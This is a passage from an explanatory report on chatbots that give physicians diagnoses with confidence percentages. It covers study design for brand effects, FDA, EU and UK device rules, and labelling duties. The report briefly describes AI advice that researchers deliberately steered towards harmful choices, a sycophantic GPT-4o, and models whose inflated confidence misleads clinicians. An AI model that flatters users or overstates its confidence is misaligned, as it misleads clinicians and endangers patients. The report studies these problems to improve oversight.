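which is positive only when *q* is above 75%. The name would slightly help physicians who use a tool that is right 80% of the time, and harm those who use one that is right 70% of the time. An average gain could still be unacceptable if the additional errors included missed bleeds.

The researchers would need to prevent physicians from recognising a product by its style. OpenEvidence users know what its answers look like, and they may doubt the label if the text reads like ChatGPT's. A pilot study could check whether the labels are believable. The researchers should also ask which products each physician already uses, because an effect among regular users may reflect experience, while an effect among physicians who have never used the product would be due to reputation. Since some labels will be false, the study needs ethical approval, and the researchers need to explain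 the false labels to participants afterwards.

### How many physicians it would need

The required sample size depends on how often physicians accept wrong answers that carry no trusted name. A starting value of 50% is plausible. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written neurocritical-care cases. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% without the steering. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Acceptance could be lower in other specialties or with less persuasive errors.

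Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 50% to 65%. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent judgments of wrong answers for each name is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.5(0.5) + 0.65(0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.5)^2} \approx 167.$$

Right answers do not count towards this total. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take about 385 judgments per name.

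If each physician judges several wrong answers, the researchers have to allow for clustering by multiplying the number required by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* counts only the wrong answers each physician judges, and *ρ* is again the similarity among one physician's judgments. With *ρ* at 0.3, the requirements are:

| Wrong answers per physician | Judgments per name | Physicians per name |
|---|---|---|
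| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 2 | 217 | 109 |
| 4 | 317 | 80 |
| 8 | 518 | 65 |

Showing each physician four wrong answers would be a reasonable compromise. Showing eight would double the number of errors each physician judges but reduce the number of physicians needed by only 15 per brand name. It would also make the tool look less reliable unless the researchers added many more right answers. The wrong answers should come from a larger pool, perhaps 20 or more, because judgments of the same case also tend to be similar.

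A comparison of two names would then need about 160 physicians, and a comparison of three about 240, or somewhat more to allow for testing several pairs. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US physicians for *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*. Their experiment used written cases that varied, among other things, how much information the physicians received about a decision support tool.

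The researchers could use fewer physicians by changing the name from case to case and comparing each physician's responses under the two names. If each physician saw four wrong answers, two under each name, about 59 physicians would be enough under the same assumptions. But a physician who sees the names change may guess the purpose of the study and try to treat both names equally, which would hide the effect.

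A result of "no significant difference" would not rule out an effect large enough to matter. With 167 independent judgments per name, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 11 percentage points in each direction. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take almost 770 judgments per name.

The experiment could also test whether a brand changes how physicians interpret the confidence rating. A physician might check an answer marked "60%" from an unfamiliar tool but accept the same answer and rating from a tool she likes. To find out, the researchers would show each name with both high and low ratings and compare how much the rating changes acceptance under each name. Detecting a 15-point difference between those changes would take about four times as many judgments in total as comparing two names alone.

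## When a tool that states its confidence is a medical device

A physician can learn little from a product's name about whether its "90%" is reliable, so she may hope that a regulator has checked. Regulators do this only if the software is a medical device, which depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. For example, a chatbot sold to physicians might read a typed history and reply "migraine, 90% confident". In the United States, it can avoid device regulation by meeting four criteria, but it would almost certainly fail to meet them if its maker intended it for emergencies such as a sudden headache. The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice to clinicians, so the same product would be a device there and would usually need outside review.

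### The four US criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusion, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers only software that meets all four of its criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace guidance from 2022, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Guidance is not binding, so a company can take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

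| Criterion | What the software must do | How the headache chatbot fares |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment | Passes with a typed history, fails if it reads the brain scan itself |
| Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Passes for symptoms and test results, less clearly for a model's general training data |
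| Recommendations | Support or provide recommendations to a health care professional | Fails with a single diagnosis, although FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
| Independent review | Enable the professional to review the basis of the advice, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Fails for urgent decisions, and otherwise depends on what the product explains |

A chatbot function can meet the inputs criterion if a physician types in the radiologist's written report, but a function that interprets an uploaded scan is a device. A phone photograph of a rash counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. One blood pressure reading is medical information, while a continuous glucose recording is a pattern. A product can combine device and non-device functions, so adding image analysis does not automatically turn its text functions into devices.

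It is harder to tell how the medical information criterion applies to a language model. FDA accepts clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and similar independently verified material. A chatbot that retrieves a guideline can show the physician its source, but a model that answers from its training usually cannot show which texts produced the answer, some of which may be unreliable. The guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods, and none of its examples is a chatbot.

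### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The 2022 edition of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* was much less favourable to a diagnosis with a percentage.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score or probability for a specific disease | Fails the recommendations criterion | FDA deleted this statement and lists some risk scores among the functions it does not intend to regulate |
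| Single recommendation | Fails the recommendations criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the recommendations and review criteria | Fail the review criterion, though several examples still cite both |
| Automation bias | A reason for both criteria, with a warning that a single answer may increase it | A reason for the review criterion only, without that warning |
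| Explaining the basis of the advice | Plain-language account of inputs, logic, data and validation | Mostly the same topics, with less detail where appropriate and the most relevant information first |

Under the 2022 guidance, "migraine, 90%" would probably have failed the recommendations criterion both because it gives a single diagnosis and because it includes a percentage. To the physician reading it, 90% confidence that a woman has migraine is an estimate of the probability that she has it, though a vendor could have argued that stated confidence, unlike a risk score, describes the model's answer and not the patient. Deleting the statement about probabilities removed one obstacle to meeting the criterion, but neither edition discusses a model's confidence in its own answer, so it remains unclear how FDA would treat the rating.

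Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA chose "enforcement discretion" for risk scores rather than declaring that they now meet the recommendations criterion. This means that the software remains a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The agency can later withdraw that discretion. A hospital that buys such a product therefore has a device that no regulator has reviewed and whose regulatory status could change even if the software stays the same.

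Whether FDA intends to regulate a risk score also depends on how far ahead it predicts. FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency does not say how much longer than 24 hours the period must be. Another example, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, shows that 90 days is long enough in at least one setting.

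FDA's diagnostic example is software that suggests possible conditions from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may offer a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". FDA doesn't define "highly improbable" with a number, but the chatbot's own rating leaves a 10% chance of another diagnosis, which could be a bleed if the onset was abrupt. The displayed percentage could therefore count against the vendor. A model that stated 99% would appear to fit the example better even if it were only more overconfident, so the vendor should have to show from patient data that the alternatives are improbable.

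A ranked list that included both migraine and a bleed would meet the recommendations criterion without enforcement discretion, because FDA accepts prioritised lists of diagnostic options. It would also be more useful to the physician, if the model can produce a good one. It is less certain whether the vendor could put a percentage beside each entry. The 2022 guidance ruled out disease probabilities, and the 2026 guidance neither forbids them in a list nor gives an example that includes them.

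Urgency is a bigger obstacle for software used in the emergency department. FDA reasons that a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Enforcement discretion does not help, because the software must still meet the review criterion. For example, the agency would leave alone software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not software that does so for acute back pain after an injury. By analogy, a chatbot for long-standing headaches in an outpatient clinic might escape regulation, while the same model sold for sudden headaches would be a device.

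Gonzalez and Newberger argue that moving the discussion of urgency from one criterion to another changes little, because software that fails either one is a device. Removing the warning about single answers could matter more, because that warning was FDA's stated reason for preferring lists. The trials by Qazi's team did not compare a single answer with a list, so they do not directly support either version of the guidance.

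### Whether a percentage helps physicians review the advice

For a tool to meet the review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data. FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge how strong a recommendation is.

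A percentage could help with that judgment. A low rating can prompt a physician to look for a missing detail, and if the vendor has tested the rating on similar patients, she can learn from it how often such answers are right. But the number does not show why the model chose migraine. She cannot check "90%" against anything in the history, so she can only accept it or do the diagnostic work herself.

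In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has enough time and training. FDA still considers the software a device because the vendor does not adequately disclose the inputs, does not say whether it used separate data for development and validation, and does not identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation. A statement such as "90% confident" would not supply any of this information.

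A more useful display for the headache case would show that the patient has a long history of migraine, that nobody has recorded how quickly the pain reached its peak, and that a rapid peak would make a bleed more likely. The physician could ask about the onset and revise the diagnosis. This explanation also needs testing, because a language model can generate a plausible one that does not reflect what determined its answer.

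The percentage may also make physicians less inclined to review the advice, since inflated confidence ratings increased reliance in Li and colleagues' experiment with members of the public. FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the review criterion. For this chatbot, the natural test would compare how often physicians check and reject wrong answers when the percentage is shown and when it is not.

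Such a test might not settle the legal question, because the statute concerns what the software is *intended* to do. A vendor could argue that it supplied everything needed for an independent review and never intended physicians to rely primarily on the advice. That argument would be less convincing if most physicians did rely primarily on it, but the statute sets no rate of over-reliance at which software becomes a device.

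### General chatbots and reference products

A general chatbot can give the same diagnosis and percentage without being a medical device if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis. Regulators infer intent largely from the company's claims and the product's labelling and design. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's oversight does not currently cover commercial chatbots. The surveys of hospital doctors showed that many use them for clinical work anyway.

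The system therefore gives vendors a reason to avoid medical claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most current generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by focusing on administrative work or following established guidelines. A general assistant may avoid the regulatory scrutiny that a chatbot marketed as diagnosing headaches invites, even if physicians ask both products the same question.

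Reference products can fall outside the medical device rules in another way. FDA's examples of non-device functions include matching a patient's details to peer-reviewed literature and providing reference information about a disease. A chatbot that finds studies of sudden headache fits these examples well. If it also says that this patient has migraine, it is making a diagnostic recommendation and has to meet the criteria for one, even if it cites studies to support the diagnosis.

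These boundaries are hard to maintain with open-ended software. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises that a generative AI product is difficult to confine to its intended use because its inputs are broad and its outputs vary. For example, a physician might first ask for a guideline and, two messages later, ask whether her patient can go home.

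### Whether FDA has authorised a device built on a language model

Public statements conflict on whether FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the agency had already cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc, which says the app uses "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found the clearance, dated 23 December 2025, in FDA's database.

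The app's design may explain this. Its language model talks with patients, while a fixed algorithm adjusts insulin doses under a plan set by the patient's doctor. FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. The agency defines a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If FDA considers the dosing algorithm to be the essential part, both statements could be correct. This is only a possible explanation, because conversation by voice or text also looks like an important part of the app's functionality.

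Neither account includes a chatbot that gives physicians a diagnosis and a percentage. The FDA has also granted "breakthrough" status to tools that draft chest X-ray reports, including Cognita Chest X-Ray in March 2026 and Aidoc's First Read in June. That status supports a product's development and review but does not mean the agency has cleared or approved it, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

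### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. That purpose comes from the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the clinical evaluation. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can therefore fall outside the rules, as it can in the United States. But a chatbot sold to physicians for diagnosing headaches is a device, even if it explains its reasoning well enough for them to review.

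Rule 11 of the regulation then determines the chatbot's risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed bleed can be fatal, so a literal reading of the rule would put the headache chatbot in class III.

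The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, gives a more graded interpretation in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. It classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by how much the software's information contributes to the decision. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses is in class III, software that drives clinical management is in class IIb, and software that informs clinical management is in class IIa. A chatbot's answer of "Migraine, 90% confident" looks more like a diagnosis, though a vendor might argue that the chatbot only informs the physician. The answer would look almost as much like a diagnosis without the percentage.

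A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess devices in class IIa and above. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device and needs this assessment is high-risk. The chatbot would therefore be high-risk whether it was in class IIa, IIb or III, and its provider would have to meet further duties on information, human oversight and accuracy.

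Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The medical device rules already apply, so a diagnostic chatbot still needs the assessment its device class requires before a vendor can sell it.

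The requirements could also become lighter. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would put some software in lower classes and apply less of the AI Act directly to medical devices. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before either change takes effect, so a hospital should not accept the proposed class as a product's current one.

### The United Kingdom

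The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. In Great Britain, it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law and do not contain Rule 11. Some diagnostic software can therefore be in class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance, while the EU would require a notified body to assess it. The MHRA has said it intends to move some software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation, so the same product can be in a different class there than in Great Britain.

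The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on the problems of particular AI products in a supervised setting. The pilot included a language model tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines, so the pilot is relevant to the headache chatbot. Taking part does not mean a product is authorised, and a hospital should still ask for its device class and the evidence behind its ratings.

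### Lighter or stricter treatment

King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* makes a legal argument for lighter regulation, contending that the 2022 limits on risk scores, urgent advice and single options contradicted the statute, which requires only that software support or provide recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports similar criticism, including from the current chairman of the Senate health committee. The argument is more convincing for the recommendations criterion, since a single recommendation is still a recommendation. It is weaker for the review criterion, because Congress required that clinicians be able to examine the basis of the advice.

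The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI model developers, which have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. If strict rules kept a well-tested medical chatbot off the market, physicians might turn to a general one that nobody had tested for medical use.

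One argument for stricter treatment is that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Gonzalez and Newberger raise this concern and ask whether FDA's January revision put innovation ahead of patient safety, though they agree that the agency has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. They also note that FDA made the changes without seeking public comment. The danger of poor validation is well documented for stated confidence, because models often give high ratings to wrong answers.

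Advocates of lighter rules can reply that a professional reviews the software's output before it affects the patient. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a clinician may be better placed than a patient to recognise a questionable answer. The evidence only partly supports this, since early-stage residents in the breast imaging simulation and AI-trained physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial did worse when given faulty advice. A regulator that relies on clinicians to catch errors should ask for evidence that the product's users do so.

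The Cures Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring a software function that falls outside the device rules back under regulation. The Secretary must first find, after notice and public comment, that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This safeguard depends on someone noticing the harm, which is difficult when physicians use many products and nobody records which advice they followed.

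On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on a possible framework for generative AI. The paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. It describes risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a risk score that directs no action with software that tells a patient to seek emergency care. The headache chatbot would rank low on independence and high on harm. But if physicians skip the scan because the chatbot states a high percentage, it influences care more than its formal role suggests, and the framework should take that into account.

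The agency also raises the possibility of assessing a device's competence somewhat as physicians are assessed, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. According to National Law Review, testing might examine whether the device recognises urgent situations and explains uncertainty. Both would be relevant to the chatbot, but a device can explain uncertainty fluently and still give a badly calibrated rating, so the tests would also need to measure calibration and discrimination. The proposals drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

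Perhaps the most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to clinicians sooner, but rare, dangerous errors take a long time to detect. Suppose an update doubles the share of bleeds that the chatbot calls migraine, from 5% to 10%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change, investigators would need

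$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.05(0.95) + 0.10(0.90)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 431$$

patients with bleeds before the update and as many after it. A hospital that sees 40 such patients a year would need almost 11 years of data on each side. If 100 similar hospitals pooled their results, they could collect enough cases after the update in about six weeks, provided that they recorded what the chatbot had said and later learned which patients had a bleed.

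## What labelling must say and should say about confidence

A physician who sees "95%" beside a diagnosis needs to know how often answers with that rating have been right. This figure belongs in the labelling, which is the information a manufacturer supplies with a device, including its instructions and on-screen text. The main American and European labelling rules do not specifically require the figure, but they do require information about performance and ban misleading claims. Those duties arguably cover a confidence rating that the manufacturer knows is inflated.

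### Misleading labelling in the United States

Under section 502(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular", and selling a misbranded device is illegal. Under section 201(n), labelling can also mislead by leaving out facts that matter in light of its claims or of what may happen when people use the device. These sections are binding but don't mention AI.

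Suppose the headache chatbot is a device, and its maker's own test matches the earlier example of 100 answers, where 48 of the 60 answers rated "95%" were right. The display "95% confident" is literally true, because the model did generate that number. But many physicians would probably take it to mean that such answers are right 95% of the time, and the maker knows that only 80% were right in its test. Leaving out that result looks like an omission that section 201(n) covers. The maker could reply that "confident" describes the model's output, not its accuracy. It could test that defence by asking physicians how many of 20 answers marked "95%" they would expect to be right. If most of them said 19, when the test result implies 16, the defence would be weak.

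A confidence rating generated for one patient less clearly counts as labelling. The Act defines labelling as written, printed or graphic matter on a device or accompanying it. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) treats labelling as only one part of a device's user interface, so a vendor could argue that the rating is device output rather than labelling. The maker's fixed explanation of the rating, such as a help page or a note under the number, is much more clearly labelling.

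Section 502(f) and the regulations in 21 CFR 801 also require adequate directions for use. For a prescription device, the labelling must give a licensed practitioner enough information to use the device safely for its intended purposes. A physician can hardly use "95%" safely without knowing what it meant in testing, so by inference this duty covers confidence ratings. Two narrower rules limit what a vendor can claim. Under 21 CFR 801.6, a false or misleading comparison with another device makes a device misbranded, which could apply to an unfounded claim that a product is "better calibrated" than a competitor's. Under 21 CFR 807.97, a company may not imply that a device has official FDA approval because it went through the agency's premarket notification process.

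These rules apply only to devices. If a general chatbot is not a device, physicians must rely on broader law, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices.

### What FDA recommends for AI devices

FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is much more specific, but it is only advice. The agency issued it as a draft for comment on 7 January 2025, marked "Not for Implementation". Hospitals and vendors should check whether a final version has replaced it, though a final version would not be binding either.

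The draft recommends that labelling explain what the model's output means and how clinicians should use it. It also recommends describing the data behind the model, the validation study, known limitations and performance in important subgroups. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty in that estimate, not in the model's output for a particular patient. The example metrics include sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, but the labelling list includes no measure of calibration.

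AUROC could also confuse readers, because on a device label it would normally describe how well the software separates patients who have a disease from those who don't. The AUROC of 0.61 in the 100-answer example describes how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A product could score well on one measure and badly on the other, so the label has to identify which one it reports.

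The draft comes closest to addressing confidence ratings when it recommends explaining "any additional metrics or visualizations used to add context to the model output". A percentage or traffic light beside a diagnosis fits that description. The draft also recommends disclosing limitations too mild for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included few patients with a rare presentation, users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis. The same reasoning applies when a test set contains few bleeds and the model suggests migraine.

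The FDA treats misunderstood or missing information as a risk that manufacturers should assess and control. It wants important information to appear when and where users need it, not just in a manual. Manufacturers applying to market a device should show the agency the interface, for example in screenshots, sample reports or a video. A reviewer could then see if, say, a confidence of "95%" appears in large type while its explanation is two clicks away.

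The draft suggests a model card as an optional way to organise this information. A model card is a short standard summary of a model's purpose, performance and limitations. A card without information on confidence ratings would not help the physician interpret the "95%".

### The federal rule on source attributes

Another federal rule required more disclosure, but the government is removing that requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, which hospitals need to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, who it is for, its known risks, its training data,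 how its developer validated it and how well it performs.

The rule covered language models only in some settings. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* gives a law firm's view that they would probably count as predictive tools if a developer of certified software supplied them to support decisions. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the duty also applied to another company's tool if the certified developer offered it as part of its own product. The rule did not cover a chatbot that a physician opened separately in her browser.

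In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirements, which it called "model card" requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. ONC narrowed other parts of the proposal but went ahead with the removal. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and removes the source attributes and the related risk management duties, effective 28 December 2026.

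Developers may still have to give customers this information under contracts, FDA rules or nondiscrimination law, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes. For a decision support tool that is not a device, the hospital's contract will often be the most practical way to get it.

### Labelling in the European Union

Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation bars text, names, trademarks, pictures and other signs that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. It covers labelling, instructions and advertising. A manufacturer can breach it by claiming properties that a device lacks, creating a false impression about diagnosis, or failing to mention a likely risk.

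Unlike the rule on source attributes, Article 7 applies directly to brand names. The ban could cover a name that suggests certainty, or a journal's logo that suggests its editors checked each answer. The wording "may mislead" means a regulator would not need to show that a physician had relied on a false impression. That matters because researchers have not yet isolated the effect of a product's name on clinicians.

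Section 23 of the regulation's Annex I sets out what labels and instructions must contain. The instructions must cover intended users and patients, performance, remaining risks and limitations, in a form suited to the user's training. If a device has a measuring function, the instructions must also state the accuracy claimed for it. Section 15 requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The comparison with measuring devices is persuasive because a physician may read a confidence rating like a measurement, even though it is not one in the ordinary sense.

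Section 4 of the annex requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and finally through safety information and training. A manufacturer that knows answers rated "95%" are right only 80% of the time should therefore correct the number or stop displaying it, rather than start by adding a footnote.

The AI Act will add duties for high-risk medical devices from August 2028:

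- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it and, where applicable, the information needed to interpret its output. A displayed "95%" is part of the output, so a manufacturer should explain how often answers with that rating were right.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to interpret and override the output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names expressly.
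- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the instructions to declare that level and the relevant metrics.

Under these articles, a manufacturer could declare that its chatbot got 74% of test cases right without explaining what any of its confidence ratings meant. Article 15 does not specify a metric for confidence, so Article 13's duty to help users interpret the output is the stronger basis for demanding one.

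Great Britain's older device rules also require manufacturers to provide instructions and, for measuring devices, to state the accuracy they claim. The rules have no direct counterpart to Article 7, so misleading claims fall mainly under general marketing law.

### Titles that imply a medical licence

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. It covers advertising and the way the product works, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. A chatbot that introduced itself to patients as "your nurse" could break this law.

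AB 489 mainly protects members of the public who might think they are talking to a nurse or doctor. A physician who opens a decision support tool usually knows that it is software. She could still give too much weight to a professional-sounding name, but the law does not regulate misplaced trust in a product that is openly AI. It also does not address a statement such as "95% confident" unless the surrounding text implies that the confidence is a licensed person's.

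### Which rules mention confidence

| Rule | Status | Closest requirement | How it reaches confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 502 and 21 CFR 801 | Binding for US devices | No misleading labelling, and adequate directions for use | By inference |
| FDA's 2025 draft guidance | Advice | Performance, meaning of the output and any additional metrics | By inference in its labelling list |
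| Source attributes | Binding on certified developers until 28 December 2026 | Validation and performance | By inference |
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding for EU devices | No misleading claims, and limits of accuracy | By inference |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Binding for high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | Accuracy metrics and help with interpreting output | By inference, though it names automation bias |
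| California's AB 489 | Binding in California | No implied medical licence | It does not reach them |

FDA's draft and the Medical Device Regulation both use "calibration" to mean procedures that keep equipment working properly, such as adjusting a sensor. Compliance with those passages would not show whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### A draft label

The following label uses the results of the 100-answer example. The details about patients, reviewers and versions are invented.

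| Item | Draft text |
|---|---|
| What "95%" meant in testing | 48 of 60 answers with this rating were right (80%). The true figure could plausibly be between 68% and 88%. |
| Other ratings | "85%": 21 of 30 were right (70%). "60%": 5 of 10 were right, too few for a precise figure. |
| Finding errors | Checking every answer rated below 95% would have caught 14 of the 26 errors. The other 12 were rated 95%. |
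| Test cases | 100 typed histories of adults who came to one hospital with a headache. Two neurologists established the diagnoses without seeing the ratings. Four patients had a bleed. |
| Version | Model 2.1, tested in March 2026 with literature search switched on. If your screen shows another version, these figures do not apply. |
| How the tool produces the rating | The language model generates the percentage as text. It is not a measurement or a validated probability that this patient has the diagnosis. |
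| When not to use it | Do not use the rating to rule out a bleed or to decide against a scan. The test included no children or pregnant patients. |

The label gives the number of bleeds because the overall results could be falsely reassuring. Even if the chatbot had identified all four, its true rate of missed bleeds could plausibly be as high as about 49%, so the statement that it "missed no bleeds in testing" would be accurate but highly misleading.

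A vendor that sells its chatbot to emergency departments for sudden headaches cannot disclaim that use just by stating in the instructions that the chatbot should not be used to rule out a bleed, because regulators also consider the vendor's other claims and the product's design. If the chatbot is unsafe for sudden headaches, it should ask how the pain began and withhold its answer when the onset was sudden.

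For everyday use, most of the label could be placed behind a link, with one line beside the rating: "In testing, 48 of 60 answers with this rating were right." Better still, the manufacturer could recalibrate the rating to 80% and update the label to match.

Recalibration would not improve the ratings' discrimination, which in this test might have been no better than chance. While drafting the label, the manufacturer may conclude that it has too little evidence to justify displaying the rating.

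### Whether clinicians would read it

In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask hospital leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" Less than two years later, according to National Law Review, ONC justified removing them partly by saying that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with them.

This is weak evidence about labels in general. The reports came from companies that had to produce the information and stood to save money if the requirement ended. Its location may also have discouraged readers. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the original rule let developers display the information directly, put it behind further clicks or link to it. A physician with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a page listing 31 attributes, even if they are useful.

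Label information can be useful even if few clinicians read it. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy a tool needs the full test results, though perhaps only once. Hundreds of clinicians may then use the tool without ever opening the label, so they need a short explanation beside the rating and a way to find the rest.

Before selling the product, a manufacturer can test whether clinicians understand the short version. It could show physicians the screen for a few seconds during a realistic case, then ask how many out of ten answers with the rating shown they expect to be right. With the draft text, the right answer is about eight. Physicians who answer "nine or ten" either missed the line or didn't believe it.

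### Whether warnings change behaviour

Clinicians can understand a warning and still follow bad advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 members of the public. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o the researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except in a comparison group that saw none. Depending on the group, the banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, warned that it might agree with users when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

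The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its moral qualities by 0.18, both small changes. Neither significantly reduced participants' belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the conflict.

The contrast between trust and behaviour is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warning that mentioned harm reduced participants' belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the statistically significant fall of 0.11 in performance trust. The interval for the change in belief ran from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. The researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered, so they could not rule out a worthwhile benefit on this outcome. They could rule one out for willingness to repair the conflict,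 where the interval for the same warning included a benefit of at most 0.09.

A warning may help more with a diagnosis than with a personal conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning does not change, and a physician has more ways to act on a warning, such as ordering a scan. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that "AI can make mistakes" will protect patients. The same warning appears beside every answer, so it does not help the physician decide which one to check.

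More specific information has had mixed results. The accuracy figure and traffic light in Qazi's later trial helped physicians, but Li and colleagues' warnings about overconfidence also made people less likely to use correct advice.

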